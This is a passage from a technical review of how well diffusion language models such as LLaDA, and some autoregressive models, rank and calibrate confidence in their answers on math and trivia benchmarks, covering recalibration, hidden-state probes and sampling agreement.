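When Li and colleagues resampled the problems 2,000 times, LLaDA's AUROC exceeded Qwen's by 0.170 to 0.259 in 95% of the resamples, so the difference is not due to the particular problems sampled. Answer length doesn't explain the difference either. In three groups of answers sorted by length, LLaDA's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.85, and Qwen's was between 0.58 and 0.67.

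LLaDA solved 62.9% of the problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 31.2% when answers were grouped into 10, 15 or 30 equal ranges of confidence, and also when they were split into 15 groups with the same number of answers. The ECE would be expected to stay the same if confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, in which case mean confidence would be about 94%.

Most of the scores are very close together. In the sample Li and colleagues used for recalibration, the middle three fifths ranged from 0.957 to 0.985. The good ranking depends on differences most people would ignore, such as 0.96 versus 0.98.

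The Brier score was 0.299, worse than the 0.233 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.629. But the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.40, compared with roughly 0.18 for the last-step scores in Lu's experiment. A straight-line map from score to probability could therefore lower the Brier score to about 0.20.

Although LLaDA's confidence ranks its answers better, Qwen's remaining answers contain fewer errors when both models drop their least confident ones, with an average error rate across cut-offs of 14.4% against LLaDA's 17.6%. Qwen solved 79.8% of the problems overall. Asking Qwen each question five times and using the level of agreement as the confidence gave an AUROC of 0.863 and an accuracy of 89.4%, but took about five times as long as LLaDA's single answer.

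### Where the ranking holds up

LLaDA's scores also ranked answers well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with an AUROC of 0.836. The AUROC was lower on GSM-Hard (0.690), which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, and on SVAMP (0.680), a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Qwen's AUROC was only slightly lower than LLaDA's on GSM-Hard, at 0.671, and was 0.560 on SVAMP. Llama's scores ranked its answers better than LLaDA's did on SVAMP.

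On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.533, little better than guessing. The autoregressive baseline reached 0.850.

Three logic and reasoning tasks from the Big-Bench Hard collection also gave poor results. LLaDA's mean confidence was between 97% and 99% on each. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.04 on a task about ordering objects and 0.02 on one about dates. Measured accuracy was 0% on the third task, which asks whether a Boolean expression is true or false. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise the answers, and that result is best ignored.

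### AUROC during denoising

For the test over time, Li and colleagues used 128 denoising steps on GSM8K. At each step they took the mean probability of the tokens at positions already filled, and computed how well this number separated the answers that turned out correct from those that turned out wrong. They then averaged the AUROCs within three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Mean AUROC | Mean confidence |
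|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0–41 | 0.519 | 0.999 |
| Middle | 42–84 | 0.566 | 0.999 |
| Late | 85–127 | 0.593 | 0.999 |

LLaDA was more confident in the correct answer in about 52% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer early in denoising, and in about 59% late in denoising. These percentages are AUROCs, and with some 830 correct and 490 wrong answers, each has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. The early figure is barely distinguishable from guessing, but the rise is too large to be chance.

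Discrimination therefore rose, meaning that the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. Sharpness did not rise, because the scores were already as close to 1 as they could be in the first phase and stayed near 1 afterward.

Calibration didn't change either. Every step is labeled by whether the final answer was correct, so accuracy is always 62.9%. With a mean confidence of 0.999, ECE is about 37% in each phase, roughly the error rate, as it is whenever confidence is always close to 1. Li and colleagues found slightly better ranking and equally bad calibration throughout, whereas Lu found much worse calibration and no sign of better ranking.

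The rise in AUROC could also come from the growing set of scored tokens. LLaDA first fills in the positions it is most confident about, which are likely to be easy words that appear in both right and wrong solutions. Later scores also include harder tokens, perhaps the results of calculations, so AUROC could rise even if confidence at each position stayed the same. Lu avoided this problem by following a fixed set of positions.

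### Why 0.593 is so far below 0.826

The late phase ends just before the extra pass over the finished answer, but AUROC is much higher in the extra pass. One reason is that each phase figure averages the AUROCs of single steps, and a single step turns out to be a noisy reading. Li and colleagues also averaged each answer's confidence over several steps before computing AUROC:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
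|---|---|---|
| Last denoising step alone | 0.547 | 37.1% |
| Mean over all steps | 0.724 | 37.0% |
| Mean over the last 8 steps | 0.731 | 37.0% |
| Extra pass over the finished answer | 0.826 | 31.2% |

The best step average tried, over steps 97 to 128, reached 0.761. Averaging clearly helps, but the scores from denoising still do worse than those from the extra pass.

The result at the last step is odd because the text is almost finished by then. The model's input is nearly the same as in the extra pass, so its probabilities should be nearly the same too. Yet mean confidence is 0.999 at the last step and about 0.94 in the extra pass. Li and colleagues note that the scores from denoising are highly saturated, but saturation alone doesn't change how the scores rank the answers.

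The two scores may therefore measure different things. LLaDA's standard decoder gives every filled token a fixed value of 1. If the denoising record includes these values, only the newest tokens distinguish one answer from another at each step. This would explain the mean of 0.999, the weak ranking at single steps and the large gain from averaging over steps. This is a guess, but if it is right, the constant 0.999 comes from the decoder and is not evidence about calibration during denoising.

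If the scores are instead comparable, and the extra pass is the latest reading, AUROC rises from 0.547 to 0.826 and ECE falls from 37.1% to 31.2%. Ranking and calibration both improve, which doesn't fit the pattern of better ranking with worse calibration.

In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) studied 32,000 runs of LLaDA and a similar model called Dream. The study measured how much of an output had settled at each point in denoising and whether 20 runs on the same question ended in the same answer. Runs agreed more when outputs settled early, and this link grew stronger as denoising went on. But the link was not statistically significant on GSM8K, and all 20 runs sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

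### Confidence recorded as tokens are filled in

Two studies by other groups, the Bayesian reordering study and *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), measured LLaDA's confidence on GSM8K at an earlier point, when the decoder fills each position. Both score an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities at that point.

| Study | When confidence is read | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
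|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Finished answer | 62.9% | about 94% | 31.2% | 0.826 |
| *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* | As tokens are filled in | 76.1% | about 94% | 17.5% | – |
| Yadav and colleagues | As tokens are filled in | 56.0% | 98.8% | 42.8% | 0.666 |

For the first two rows, mean confidence is calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which again assumes overconfidence in every group. Accuracy varies by 20 percentage points because the three studies used different decoding settings, but mean confidence varies by only about 5 points, so most of the variation in ECE comes from accuracy. The ECE of 31.2% therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as on LLaDA and the benchmark.

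The AUROC figures are the closest available comparison of early and late confidence readings for whole answers, and the late reading separates right answers from wrong ones better (0.826 against 0.666). Yadav and colleagues suggest that their lower figure comes from a smaller generation budget and a different way of computing the score. The type of average probably isn't the reason, because Li and colleagues got similar AUROCs on a subsample of GSM8K with the ordinary mean (about 0.855) and the geometric mean (about 0.84). The remaining explanations are the generation budget and the time of reading, and the two studies don't show how much each contributes.

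*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result from tests of many confidence scores on LLaDA-1.5, a later version of the model. The tests measured how much accuracy improves when the model drops its least confident answers, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is the best possible order. On GSM8K, perplexity and sequence probability, two standard scores borrowed from autoregressive models, got 0.04 and 0.09. Confidence recorded as each token was filled in got 0.30. Small choices about which probabilities to use, and from which pass, seem to matter at least as much as how late confidence is measured.

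### The internal consistency explanation

Li and colleagues think the score from the extra pass measures how well the parts of an answer fit together. Suppose a solution calculates a price as 72 and then uses 68 two lines later. In the extra pass, LLaDA conditions every token on the whole answer, so the conflict can lower the probability of both numbers. But a short trivia answer can be wrong without contradicting itself, as in the fluent sentence "Yale is in Boston." If they are right, the score should rank answers well in math and poorly in trivia, and it mostly does.

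It also offers a reason for the overconfidence. A solution can be coherent throughout and still answer the wrong question, for instance because the model misread the problem at the start, and such a solution would get a high score. Yadav and colleagues use the same explanation for why ranking falls close to chance when the questions contain typos.

Predicting masked tokens may teach LLaDA which tokens belong together, which would partly explain how it could detect conflicts between visible tokens even though its training scores only masked ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on Sudoku from scratch in the standard way, and it gave correct visible digits 8.2 times as much confidence as wrong ones. When they also trained a model to correct wrong visible digits, the ratio exceeded 10,000. The standard objective therefore produces some sensitivity to visible errors, but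 far less than direct training does.

Li and colleagues tested the explanation by introducing deliberate errors. They wrote 500 pairs of sums that differed only in the result, such as 23 + 45 = 68 and 23 + 45 = 72, and 500 pairs of factual statements in which the second replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. They measured the mean probability of the result or answer tokens.

| Substitution | Model | Correct version | Wrong version | Drop (points) | AUROC |
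|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | LLaDA | 98.7% | 73.1% | 25.6 | 0.996 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 57.3% | 40.5 | 1.000 |
| Factual | LLaDA | 88.8% | 86.6% | 2.2 | 0.571 |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 13.5% | 17.9 | 0.734 |

LLaDA's confidence drops more than ten times as far for a wrong sum as for a wrong fact, which fits the explanation. Its confidence in wrong sums is still 73%, perhaps because the model tends to repeat what is in its input, including the wrong number.

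Qwen's confidence dropped further than LLaDA's for both kinds of error, and it separated right from wrong sums perfectly. Sensitivity to bad arithmetic is therefore not unique to diffusion models. It also cannot by itself explain why LLaDA ranks GSM8K answers better, since Qwen's confidence dropped more but Qwen ranks them worse.

Two differences between the planted errors and real ones may account for this. First, in a planted error such as 23 + 45 = 72, the information that exposes the error comes before the wrong number, so a left-to-right model can use it. LLaDA should have an advantage only when the conflict appears later in the solution, so a better test would put the contradicting step after the planted error. Second, the experimenters chose the planted errors, whereas in a real solution the model makes its own. When Qwen writes a wrong number, it has usually assigned that number a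 high probability. LLaDA's extra pass re-evaluates the number using the rest of the solution, but Qwen's score includes no such pass.

Li and colleagues call consistency a useful description of what the score tracks and make no causal claim about denoising. That caution seems right, because although the explanation accounts for the difference between math and trivia, the planted errors do not test the part of it that would distinguish LLaDA from an autoregressive model.

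### Recalibration on held-out problems

The final scores rank answers well, so recalibration should be able to turn them into useful probabilities. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature on 30% of each benchmark and tested it on the other 70%.

| Benchmark | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.0% | 12.1% | 0.826 |
| MATH-500 | 73.7% | 42.5% | 0.848 |
| GSM-Hard | 67.6% | 33.2% | 0.684 |
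| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 38.9% | 0.534 |

AUROC stayed the same, as it must with a single temperature. ECE fell on every benchmark, but an ECE of 42.5% is still terrible.

Most of the remaining error on the harder benchmarks comes from temperature scaling itself, which can't move a score from above 50% to below it. Nearly all of LLaDA's raw scores are probably well above 50%. On MATH-500, confidence exceeded accuracy by 73.7 points, and confidence can't be more than 100%, so LLaDA solved at most about 26% of the problems. If every scaled score stays at 50% or higher, ECE can't fall below about 24%, however good the ranking is. Li and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which has no such limit, and a method that replaces each score with the accuracy of its group. Both brought ECE on GSM8K to about zero with almost no change in AUROC, but the ECE result is probably optimistic because they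 seem to have used the same answers for fitting and testing.

Yadav and colleagues repeated the recalibration with their own score and got a much better result. Temperature scaling cut ECE on GSM8K from 41.0% to 1.5%, while AUROC stayed at 0.663. The score's weaker ranking may have helped. When a score barely separates right from wrong answers, most groups of answers have an accuracy near the average, here a little above 50%, and a high temperature can bring all the scores close to that. With a score that ranks well, the lowest-scoring group may be right only a fifth of the time, and temperature scaling can't bring that group's scores down to 0.2.

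### Difficulty-aware temperature scaling

LLaDA's overconfidence grows with problem difficulty, so a single temperature corrects hard problems too little and easy ones too much. Li and colleagues therefore introduced difficulty-aware temperature scaling (DATS), which uses several temperatures. In one version, they grouped GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic operations in the reference solution. A user doesn't have that solution, so the practical version uses raw confidence as a stand-in for difficulty. It sorts the labelled answers by confidence into five equal groups and fits a temperature for each.

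With the boundaries and temperatures that Li and colleagues published, the map works out as follows:

| Raw confidence | Temperature | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.957 | 10.00 | Up to 0.58 |
| 0.957–0.971 | 7.65 | 0.60–0.61 |
| 0.971–0.979 | 3.20 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 0.979–0.985 | 2.45 | 0.83–0.85 |
| 0.985–1 | 2.45 | 0.85–1 |

Raw scores of 0.96 and 0.98 correspond to estimated chances of being right that are more than 20 percentage points apart. The bottom group's temperature of exactly 10 looks like the upper limit of the search, which suggests that these answers were right less than half the time and needed scores below 0.5.

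On held-out GSM8K problems, DATS reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 10.1%, compared with 12.1% for a single temperature. On the full sets of MATH-500, GSM-Hard and TriviaQA, it did no better than a single temperature, probably because every group reached the same limit.

Giving each group its own temperature can change the ranking, since two answers on either side of a boundary can swap places. For LLaDA, this almost never happened with five groups, but with ten, about 6% of pairs changed order and AUROC fell by 0.008. For Qwen, even five groups reordered 12% of pairs and lowered AUROC by 0.016.

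### Newer models and changes in difficulty

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 200 GSM8K problems with other LLaDA variants, including the newer LLaDA2.0-mini models. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well but was much too high, and temperature scaling left their ECE near 40%. For another variant, a fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 48.1% to 28.9%. DATS lowered it slightly less, to 29.2%, and reduced AUROC from 0.839 to 0.809.

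An ECE near 40% after scaling probably means that the models got well under half of the problems right, so scaling again could not lower the scores enough. If so, the high ECE reflects low accuracy in this test, and a method that can shift the scores might remove much of the error. These numbers are also rough, since they come from only about 60 problems for fitting and 140 for testing.

Li and colleagues checked how well recalibration carries over to problems unlike the labelled ones. They fitted the temperatures on the easier GSM8K problems and tested them on the harder ones, then did the reverse.

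| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | ECE before | One temperature | DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Easy | Hard | 37.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| LLaDA | Hard | Easy | 25.6% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | Hard | 18.7% | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | Easy | 5.5% | 12.2% | 13.8% |

LLaDA was so overconfident that even a correction fitted to problems of a different difficulty helped. Qwen was already close to calibrated on easy problems, and the correction learned from hard ones more than doubled its ECE. For LLaDA, DATS had the lowest ECE both when fitted on hard problems and applied to easy ones and when the two were swapped. In the hard-to-easy case, however, it reduced AUROC from 0.862 to 0.842, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

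## What hidden states show that diffusion confidence does not

Before a language model computes token probabilities, it computes hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers at every layer and position. These vectors may contain information about correctness that is missing from the confidence score. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states from outputs already marked right or wrong. If the probe has a higher AUROC than the model's confidence, the hidden states separate right from wrong outputs better than the confidence does.

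In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained probes on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B at seven checkpoints over 128 denoising steps. At each checkpoint, they split the output region into four equal parts, averaged the hidden states within each part and compressed the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression then used these numbers to predict whether the finished output would be correct. They tested each probe on outputs it had not been trained on.

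The four tasks were writing JSON (a structured data format) to match a template, solving GSM8K math problems, writing short Python programs (MBPP), and answering multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The ranges cover the two diffusion models, and the last column is a comparison with the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | AUROC at step 0 | Highest AUROC later | Qwen, question only |
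|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78–0.80 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.69 |
| MBPP | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.76 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.67 |

On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC rose by about 0.11 during denoising. On JSON it rose by only about 0.04, which is hard to tell from noise with 272 examples. These figures are for the best layer and region, which inflates them slightly. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.53 to 0.58 instead of the 0.50 expected by chance. When Chiu and Liu chose the layer and region without using the test outputs, AUROC fell by only 0.01 on average.

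Chiu and Liu describe this growth as unique to diffusion models. But they probed Qwen only at the end of the question, so the comparison can't show whether its hidden states would have gained as much while it wrote an answer.

### The difficulty of the question

At step 0 the probe is probably picking up how hard the question is, since every output position is still masked and there is no particular answer to assess. The last column of the table supports this. Qwen read only the question, yet a probe on its hidden states predicted the diffusion models' success about as well as a probe on their own states at step 0, except on JSON.

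Chiu and Liu also started five JSON outputs per request from different random seeds, scored them with the probe after one step, and finished only the best-scoring one. This did not improve accuracy. The early scores were useful for identifying requests likely to fail, but not for choosing the best of several attempts at the same request.

Studies of autoregressive models have found similar early signals. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness from a model's hidden states after it had read a trivia question but before it wrote a token. For programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.657 from the prompt's length alone.

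Difficulty may also explain part of the later signal. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect output, and $\lambda$ is the share of these pairs in which both outputs answer the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both outputs in such a pair, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. If researchers collect one output per question, $\lambda$ is 0, and AUROC measures only how well the score ranks answers to different questions. A perfect measure of question difficulty could then have a very high AUROC without containing any information about the answer.

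Bulut shows how large this effect can be in an autoregressive reasoning model. A probe on the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across 128 math problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

Chiu and Liu's main results use one output per question, so this limitation applies to their whole curve. The rise on GSM8K could mean that the hidden states reflect errors as LLaDA makes them, or that a partly written solution indicates the problem's difficulty more clearly than the question alone does.

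The hidden states of some finished outputs carry information about whether that particular attempt is correct. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared passing and failing programs written for the same task. The best probe on DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model for code, reached an average within-task AUROC of 0.842. The exact figure is uncertain because only 19 tasks in that test had both passing and failing programs.

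### Probes against token probabilities

Chiu and Liu compared their probe with scores from the models' own token probabilities, and the probe did clearly better on GSM8K. Each figure in the first five rows is the best result at any checkpoint, except the figure for text features, which uses the finished output.

| Score on GSM8K | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.785 | 0.818 |
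| Mean of the highest token probabilities | 0.667 | 0.646 |
| Mean entropy, reversed | 0.675 | 0.646 |
| Classifier trained on both | 0.701 | 0.639 |
| Classifier trained on text features | 0.685 | 0.567 |
| Probe, output lengths matched | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Training on labelled outputs doesn't explain most of the probe's advantage over raw token probabilities, which use no labels. A classifier trained on those probabilities with the same labels still did worse than the probe. Simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it contains the expected answer marker, don't explain most of the advantage either.

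A probe could tell from hidden states whether a GSM8K output was longer than the median with an AUROC of 0.86 for LLaDA and 0.87 for Dream, better than any probe predicted correctness. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, a correctness probe could be measuring length. Chiu and Liu therefore retrained the correctness probe on samples in which right and wrong outputs had the same distribution of lengths. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 for LLaDA and from 0.82 to 0.80 for Dream. Matching the lengths of the questions instead lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 for each model. Length thus explains a small part of the signal on GSM8K, though for LLaDA it may explain a fair share of the rise in AUROC since step 0.

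The comparison still gives the probe an advantage, because the probe had hidden states from the whole output region, including the text already written. Chiu and Liu averaged token probabilities only over the positions that were still masked, and few of these remain late in denoising. When Li and colleagues instead scored every token of LLaDA's finished answer in one extra pass, they got an AUROC of 0.826 on GSM8K without any labels, higher than the probe's 0.785.

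That score has done less well elsewhere. In *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method on LLaDA and got only 0.633 to 0.658 on GSM8K, depending on output length. They scored five answers to each question, so differences in difficulty between questions may have helped the score less than in a test with one answer per question. Using only the last ten tokens tended to rank answers better, probably because they usually contain the result.

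Two other groups found no consistent advantage for probes. Miglani and colleagues got 0.842 with their probe on DiffuCoder's programs and 0.838 with a score based on the entropy of the visible tokens. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive code model, token probabilities did slightly better than the probe (0.703 against 0.677). Both comparisons held the task fixed, but they were slightly biased toward the probe because Miglani and colleagues used the test scores to pick its best layer.

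Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested probes, scoring them on their scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for the best possible rejection order. On GSM8K, a probe on LLaDA-1.5's hidden states scored 0.31, about the same as the 0.30 for confidence recorded as the model filled in tokens. For Dream, confidence was clearly better, scoring 0.39 to the probe's 0.22. A second detector trained on the models' internals scored 0.35 for LLaDA and 0.39 for Dream.

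On ordinary prompts, hidden states beat some confidence scores but not others. The evidence for hidden states is stronger on prompts where the confidence score works badly.

### Typos in the question

Yadav and colleagues gave LLaDA 400 GSM8K problems, once as written and once with characters swapped to imitate typos. They measured LLaDA's confidence as it filled in each token.

| | Clean prompts | Prompts with typos |
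|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

Accuracy fell by almost 19 percentage points and mean confidence by less than one, so the drop in accuracy caused almost all of the increase in ECE. Discrimination also got worse. With typos, mean confidence was only 0.0022 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

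Yadav and colleagues measured confidence at the same point in generation both times, so this effect reflects a change in the prompt rather than calibration drift. It does show that a late score can lose calibration and discrimination together.

Altered numbers don't explain the poor ranking. Swapping characters can also change the numbers in a problem, which would make the original answer wrong for the new question, but AUROC was just as low (0.550) on the 46% of prompts whose numbers did not change.

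Yadav and colleagues also tested real misspellings collected from Wikipedia and got an AUROC of 0.633. But LLaDA solved 76.5% of those problems, compared with 56.0% without typos in the main test, so the settings probably differed. The drop from 0.666 to 0.633 is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm done by real typos.

They present diffusion models as losing more of their ability to rank answers than autoregressive models do. With typos, two autoregressive models ranked their answers better than LLaDA and Dream (0.628 and 0.612 against 0.575 and 0.540). But one of the two, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.741 without typos, so it lost more than LLaDA. Its remaining lead over LLaDA was not statistically significant.

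Their explanation is that LLaDA turns the damaged question into a coherent one and then solves that consistently, which keeps confidence high. To test this, they had LLaDA rewrite the questions it had got wrong and solve the rewritten versions. It repeated its original wrong answer 27% of the time and got the right answer 23% of the time, and Llama's rates were almost the same. The repeated errors fit the explanation, but half of the new answers matched neither the original answer nor the right one, so misreading the question is at most part of the explanation.

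### A wrong scale and a lost ranking

LLaDA's high confidence on GSM8K can fail in two ways, and recalibration can fix only one of them. It can correct scores that rank answers in the right order but misstate the probability that each is correct, as LLaDA's confidence does for its finished answers to clean math problems.

When right and wrong answers receive nearly the same confidence scores, temperature scaling can't help separate them, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Even a map that reorders the confidence levels must give two answers with the same score the same new value. If answers are right about 37% of the time at every confidence level, the best map gives them all a score of about 0.37, which repairs calibration but doesn't help to find errors.

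The results on prompts with typos show this clearly:

| Score | Extra full answers generated | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0 | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 0 | 0.133 | 0.575 |
| Typo detector | 0 | **0.012** | 0.533 |
| Hidden-state readout | 0 | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with one more answer | 1 | 0.394 | 0.711 |
| Readout and one more answer | 1 | 0.181 | 0.754 |
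| Agreement with ten more answers | 10 | 0.117 | **0.842** |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. Before scaling, 99.2% of LLaDA's errors had a confidence above 0.95, and afterward only 0.4% did. But scaling did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so AUROC stayed at 0.575 and the same answers would be rejected first.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, and the remaining ECE of 0.133 is roughly the gap between 0.5 and LLaDA's accuracy of 0.37. The fitted temperature also reached the upper end of the range that Yadav and colleagues searched. A method that can shift the scores could bring ECE close to zero, but it would not restore the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones. In their tests, Platt scaling left AUROC at 0.575, and a map free to reorder the confidence levels lowered it to 0.562.

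The typo detector is a probe that was trained to tell clean prompts from damaged ones and does so almost perfectly. It has the best ECE in the table but the worst AUROC. Its AUROC may be low because every prompt in this test had typos, so detecting them doesn't identify the questions that LLaDA gets wrong. Yadav and colleagues give a less likely explanation, that the probe can't rank answers because its score is the same for every possible answer to a question. That would stop it from ranking several answers to one question, but they had one answer per question, and a signal about the question can improve that ranking.

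### Reading correctness from the answer's hidden states

Since no function of confidence could restore the ranking, Yadav and colleagues used the model's hidden states instead. They averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens at one layer and passed the average to a logistic regression, which they fitted on 200 labelled answers to prompts with typos. This requires no change to the model and no extra generation. AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.665. Accuracy was 50.5% on the half of answers that the regression scored highest, compared with 42.5% on the half with the highest raw confidence and 37.2% on all answers.

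Part of this gain again comes from the difficulty of the question. A version of the readout trained on both clean and damaged prompts reached 0.720. A probe given only the question's hidden states reached 0.647, about half of the way from raw confidence to the readout's score. The other half required the answer's hidden states, so these contained some information specific to the answer, or at least to the way LLaDA solved the problem, that the confidence score lacked.

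The readout works on some tasks and not on others. Yadav and colleagues fitted it separately on eleven benchmarks, all with typos, and measured the change in AUROC:

| Benchmarks where it helped | Change | Benchmarks where it did not | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | +0.215 | HellaSwag | −0.017 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.105 | PIQA | −0.007 |
| SciQ | +0.098 | OpenBookQA | −0.007 |
| GSM8K | +0.090 | CommonsenseQA | −0.022 |
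| TriviaQA | +0.082 | Social IQa | −0.034 |
| | | WinoGrande | −0.070 |

The six tests on which the readout failed are all multiple-choice, and most test common sense, but ARC-Challenge and SciQ are multiple-choice too. On CommonsenseQA, the readout ranked answers better than confidence did in cross-validation on the labelled examples, but it failed on new ones. Yadav and colleagues suggest that it learned quirks of the dataset instead of a stable sign of correctness.

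The gain on GSM8K is also less certain than it looks in the table. It averaged 0.073 across four random sets of typos, but it was negative for one set, and the average was not statistically significant. A readout fitted on GSM8K carried over to some other kinds of typos, such as wrong keys and inserted characters. The same readout added only 0.021 on ARC-Challenge, so a user would need new labelled examples for each task.

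Correctness can be read from hidden states, but changing those states has not improved the answers. Miglani and colleagues pushed DiffuCoder's hidden states in the direction associated with passing programs while it wrote code. The model solved 14 of 30 tasks, compared with 15 without the intervention and 5 when pushed in the opposite direction. Yadav and colleagues tried a similar intervention on LLaDA and found no change in accuracy. A general signal that an answer is wrong may not contain the information needed to correct it.

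### Why extra samples rank answers better

Yadav and colleagues got the best ranking by generating more answers to the same question and measuring how many agreed with the first. With only one extra answer, this method had an AUROC of 0.711, higher than the readout's.

With one extra answer, the score has only two values, agreement or disagreement. Let $a$ be the chance that a second answer agrees with a correct first answer, and $b$ the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. Counting ties as half gives

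$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

An AUROC of 0.711 therefore means that LLaDA repeated correct answers about 42 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A math problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent mistakes tend to disagree, but a mistake the model makes every time still gets a high agreement score. More samples also give a finer scale of agreement, and AUROC rose to 0.771 with two extra answers, 0.823 with five and 0.842 with ten.

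The readout can use only information from one run, while each extra answer adds evidence about what the model does on other runs. Gathering that evidence takes much more compute, since ten extra answers require eleven full generations instead of one. Averaging the ranks from the readout and one extra answer gave 0.754, better than one extra answer alone. With three or more extra answers, agreement alone did better than the combination.

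How agreement is measured also matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the strongest sampling methods were the best on average at ranking LLaDA-1.5's outputs across eight datasets, but only slightly better than a score calculated from a single run (0.38 against 0.35 on their scale). The sampling methods also added roughly 100 times as much computing time as the single-run score. One of the best sampling methods compares the meanings of whole sampled texts. On GSM8K it scored only 0.17, while confidence recorded during generation scored 0.30. Comparing final answers worked much better for Yadav and colleagues, probably because two math solutions can look much alike but end in different numbers.

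## Confidence partway through a written chain of reasoning

Researchers measure an autoregressive model's confidence during a chain of thought either by taking the probability of the words in each reasoning step or by stopping the model after a step, making it give a final answer, and taking the probability of that answer.

A model's confidence in the step it is writing can differ greatly from its confidence in the final answer. Halfway through a long problem, it may write "12 × 6 = 72" with near certainty while its probability for the final answer is still spread over several numbers.

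Neither word probabilities nor forced answers have yet shown the full pattern of better discrimination with worse calibration. One study of word probabilities reported that calibration gets worse from step to step, but almost all of that decline occurs because the set of chains still running changes. With forced answers, confidence rises even in attempts that end wrong, and early readings seem to separate right from wrong attempts better than late ones.

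### Word probabilities at each step

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems and divided the solutions into steps. For each step $k$, Zhao averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens, $\bar{\ell}_k$, and turned the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{\ell}_k + 1.5)}}$$

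Zhao had no labels for individual steps and so compared every score with whether the solution's final answer was correct. ECE rose from 0.186 at step 0 to 0.312 at step 7.

The formula keeps the score within a narrow range. A log-probability is never above 0, so the score can't exceed 0.818. At step 0, all 300 scores lay between 0.802 and 0.818, so they fell into a single confidence group and ECE was mean confidence minus accuracy, or 0.816 − 0.630.

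Zhao notes that mean confidence stayed nearly constant from step to step. If so, we can work out the accuracy at each step by subtracting ECE from 0.816:

| Step | Chains that reach it | ECE | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.186 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.186 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 290 | 0.190 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 225 | 0.218 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.222 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 89 | 0.232 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.256 | 0.56 |
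| 7 | 25 | 0.312 | 0.50 |

Zhao gives two sets of counts. The set in this table fits the reported total of 1,474 steps. The other set, which has 42 chains at step 7, adds up to more.

### Harder problems at the later steps

Nearly all of the reported drift comes from shorter chains dropping out of the sample. Each chain is labeled by its final answer, so its label is the same at every step, and accuracy can fall between step 0 and step 7 only because the sample changes. About half of the 25 chains that reached step 7 ended in a correct answer. Those chains already had scores between 0.802 and 0.818 at step 0, so their ECE was about 0.30 from the start.

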